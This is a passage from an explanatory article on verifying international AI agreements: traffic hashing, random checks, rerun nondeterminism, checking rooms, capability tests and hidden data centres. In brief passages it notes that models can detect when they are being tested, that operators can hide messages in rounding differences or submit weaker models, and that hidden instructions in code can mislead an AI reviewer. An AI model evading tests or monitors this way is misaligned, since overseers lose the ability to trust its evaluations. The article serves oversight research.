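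| Monitoring | Hashes of all traffic | Signed pictures from an IAEA camera | Inspectors can't view the traffic |
| Random challenge | Nothing new | Choosing bunkers at random | The operator can no longer change the contents |
| Rerun | Nothing directly | Analysis of a sample by two laboratories | Only machines see the contents |
| Verdict | A statement of compliance | Green light on a plutonium detector | The room can repeat the test later |

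If all 3,000 records pass, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the site's records are false. If 0.1% were false, the chance of picking 3,000 good records would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. This result barely depends on the size of the data centre. But if one record in a million were false, 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a false one. The method is therefore good at detecting a large hidden training run, which would leave many false or unexplained records, but poor at detecting a single forbidden question to an approved model.

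The inspection can also end without a clear verdict. An operator that can't produce traffic matching a hash has failed, but if the rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be a fault, a mistake in the settings or a lie, and somebody has to investigate. If the clusters disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and somebody has to investigate the disagreement.

### When the rerun gives a different answer

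Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A machine that kept three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still leave 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends on the chip's type, its software and how many questions it is processing together. Even if nobody cheats, a rerun can therefore produce slightly different numbers and, occasionally, a different word.

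Inspectors could tolerate small differences, but a dishonest operator could then hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the operator of a data centre with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a large model this way in less than three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak in their design.

A better remedy is to record everything that affects the rounding, so that another machine can repeat the sums in the same order. Cankaya did this in software for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Cankaya and colleagues also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results every time, apparently with little loss of speed.

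A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would require an operator to freeze all its software or retest it after every update. The commenter later accepted that this was less of a burden for running finished models, but still thought training would be much harder because each step depends on the one before. AFTUNE suggests a partial answer, since saved intermediate results let a checker start partway through. But it relies on a secure processor that rival states may not trust, and a company adapting a model for a customer has much less to hide than a government training a new one.

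False alarms are also a problem. If one honest record in a thousand failed its check, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 1,100 false alarms a year. Inspectors would soon start ignoring alarms and could miss real cheating. An AI company might also have to show its training code to clear itself after a false alarm, just as a chemical firm may have to reveal a sample's full spectrum after a false match.

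### Machines that neither side trusts

Confidential computing depends on trusting the company that made the chip. China's government would have little reason to trust an American chip to keep Chinese weights secret, and the American government would feel the same about a Chinese chip. Cankaya points out that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

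The nuclear information barriers faced the same distrust. The checking room avoids this by having no shared computer. Each state trusts only its own cluster. The shared parts are splitters and one-way links, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

But the inspecting state's cluster would then hold the other state's weights and methods in readable form, so the operator could never let it leave the building or let the inspectors service it alone. The inspecting state could also rig the cluster to leak information by reporting a false disagreement. A false report on a chosen day would give that state one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

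The draft therefore proposes a limit on such faults. If the limit were 100 a year, a malicious cluster would need 160 billion years to send out a model of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. In one year, though, it could leak the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about how the operator trained the model. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits leaking from the checking room could matter. The room might need only three racks of equipment, so a state could guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

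Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the warhead comparison, would remove the need for the inspecting state's cluster, because the operator could prove that it had run the model correctly. In one test that Cankaya describes, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That is slow, but inspectors need only a few thousand proofs. A more serious drawback is that such systems protect the weights but usually reveal the model's architecture, including the number and type of its layers, which is part of the method.

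### Test results that reveal capabilities

A rule about a finished model creates a different difficulty, because the result of the check may itself be secret. Suppose a treaty forbids models that score above 50% on a test of knowledge useful for making pathogens. If the checking room releases only "pass" or "fail", the inspectors learn from a pass that the score is 50% or less. But if they could choose a new threshold for each test, they could use ten answers to find the score to within a tenth of a percentage point. The states would therefore have to fix the thresholds and the number of tests in advance.

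A failed test also reveals to a rival that the model can do something dangerous, which makes its weights more worth stealing. The designers of the plutonium detectors did not have this problem, because everybody already knew that Russia and the United States had plutonium.

The two sides would also disagree about who may see the questions. The inspecting state would want to keep them secret so that the operator couldn't train the model to pass. The operator would want to read them first, in case the test was a program for extracting other information. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims, but accept that these may never be perfect.

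Even a trustworthy test might measure the wrong thing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that researchers still lack tests that work reliably on models that can detect when they are being tested. The operator could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Hashes help inspectors detect this substitution, because they can require the tested model to match the one in the monitored traffic.

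### Bans on training methods

Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research. One is to station auditors permanently inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. These auditors would learn the methods they were checking. Scher prefers automated review, in which an AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only information relevant to compliance. Inspectors could also require operators to submit the code for every large training run, so that software could check it for important new methods.

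This resembles the OPCW's restricted software, except that the software ignores anything it doesn't recognise, while a reviewer looking for new methods has to flag it. A rival who saw a report that a company's code contains an unfamiliar training algorithm would learn that there is something worth stealing and where to look. If a human inspector has to decide whether the flag is justified, the company must explain the algorithm to them.

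The text of the ban may also reveal secrets. If only one laboratory knows a method, naming it in a treaty would show everybody else what to try. Negotiators could safely name only methods that are already widely known. They could ban broad categories instead, but those would be much harder for an automated reviewer to apply. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should restrict.

Somebody would also have to make sure that the reviewer saw all the code and that the code contained no hidden instructions to mislead the reviewer. Cankaya's draft describes a system called Agentic Witnessing, which lets a reviewer answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" and so limits what it can leak to two bits per question. This protects weights extremely well, but the answers to a few dozen well-chosen questions might be enough to describe a training method.

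### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these methods applies to a building that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that open sources and satellites can find most data centres with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

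These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Many of the rest are probably traceable, but about a million could still be unaccounted for.

How much this matters depends on the limit. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. A hidden site of that size could therefore make a strict limit meaningless but would pose little threat to a loose one. But as training becomes more efficient, a loose limit would allow increasingly dangerous models.

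A ban on research would be even harder to enforce. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors could not realistically find every group of eight chips. But researchers often need much larger experiments to confirm that an idea works, and would need a large data centre to train an advanced model with it. Inspectors could catch them at that point by reviewing the code at declared sites, unless the researchers also had a large secret data centre.

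IAEA inspectors may find uranium particles at a site years later, even after a state has demolished the buildings. The operator of an AI data centre can erase its logs and move its chips without leaving any such trace, so Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best sources on secret projects. An inspectorate could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

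### Prototypes and readiness

Parts of the system already exist. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that manufacturers sell optical splitters in large numbers and that the German stock exchange uses devices that record network traffic at high speed. The complete gateway is much less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than one of the cables it would have to monitor. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and point out that other researchers have run a similar traffic-cleaning device at full speed.

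Automated inspectors are also at an early stage. Cankaya's draft describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI system used readings such as power, temperature and memory use to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. This is a useful first test, but the task would be much harder if the operator were determined to mislead the system.

Researchers' estimates of readiness vary with the method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make this possible. In *Verifying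 International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They suggest combining these methods with interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, which need much less preparation.

As a fallback, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires operators to switch off chips if inspectors can't be sufficiently sure that the chips are being used within the rules. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off. This reveals nothing about weights or methods, but it makes the chips useless, so a state would accept it only if it feared its rival's AI more than it valued its own.

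Daley doubts that better technology will solve the problem. An inspection should let the inspected state confirm that only the agreed information leaves, a property he calls "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state. Better analysis could also make harmless-looking data more revealing. For example, the timing of thousands of hashes might show when a laboratory was busiest, even though nobody could read the traffic.

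Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and an opponent of a treaty could object that 3,000 clean records don't prove the next one is clean. Daley compares this with the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.
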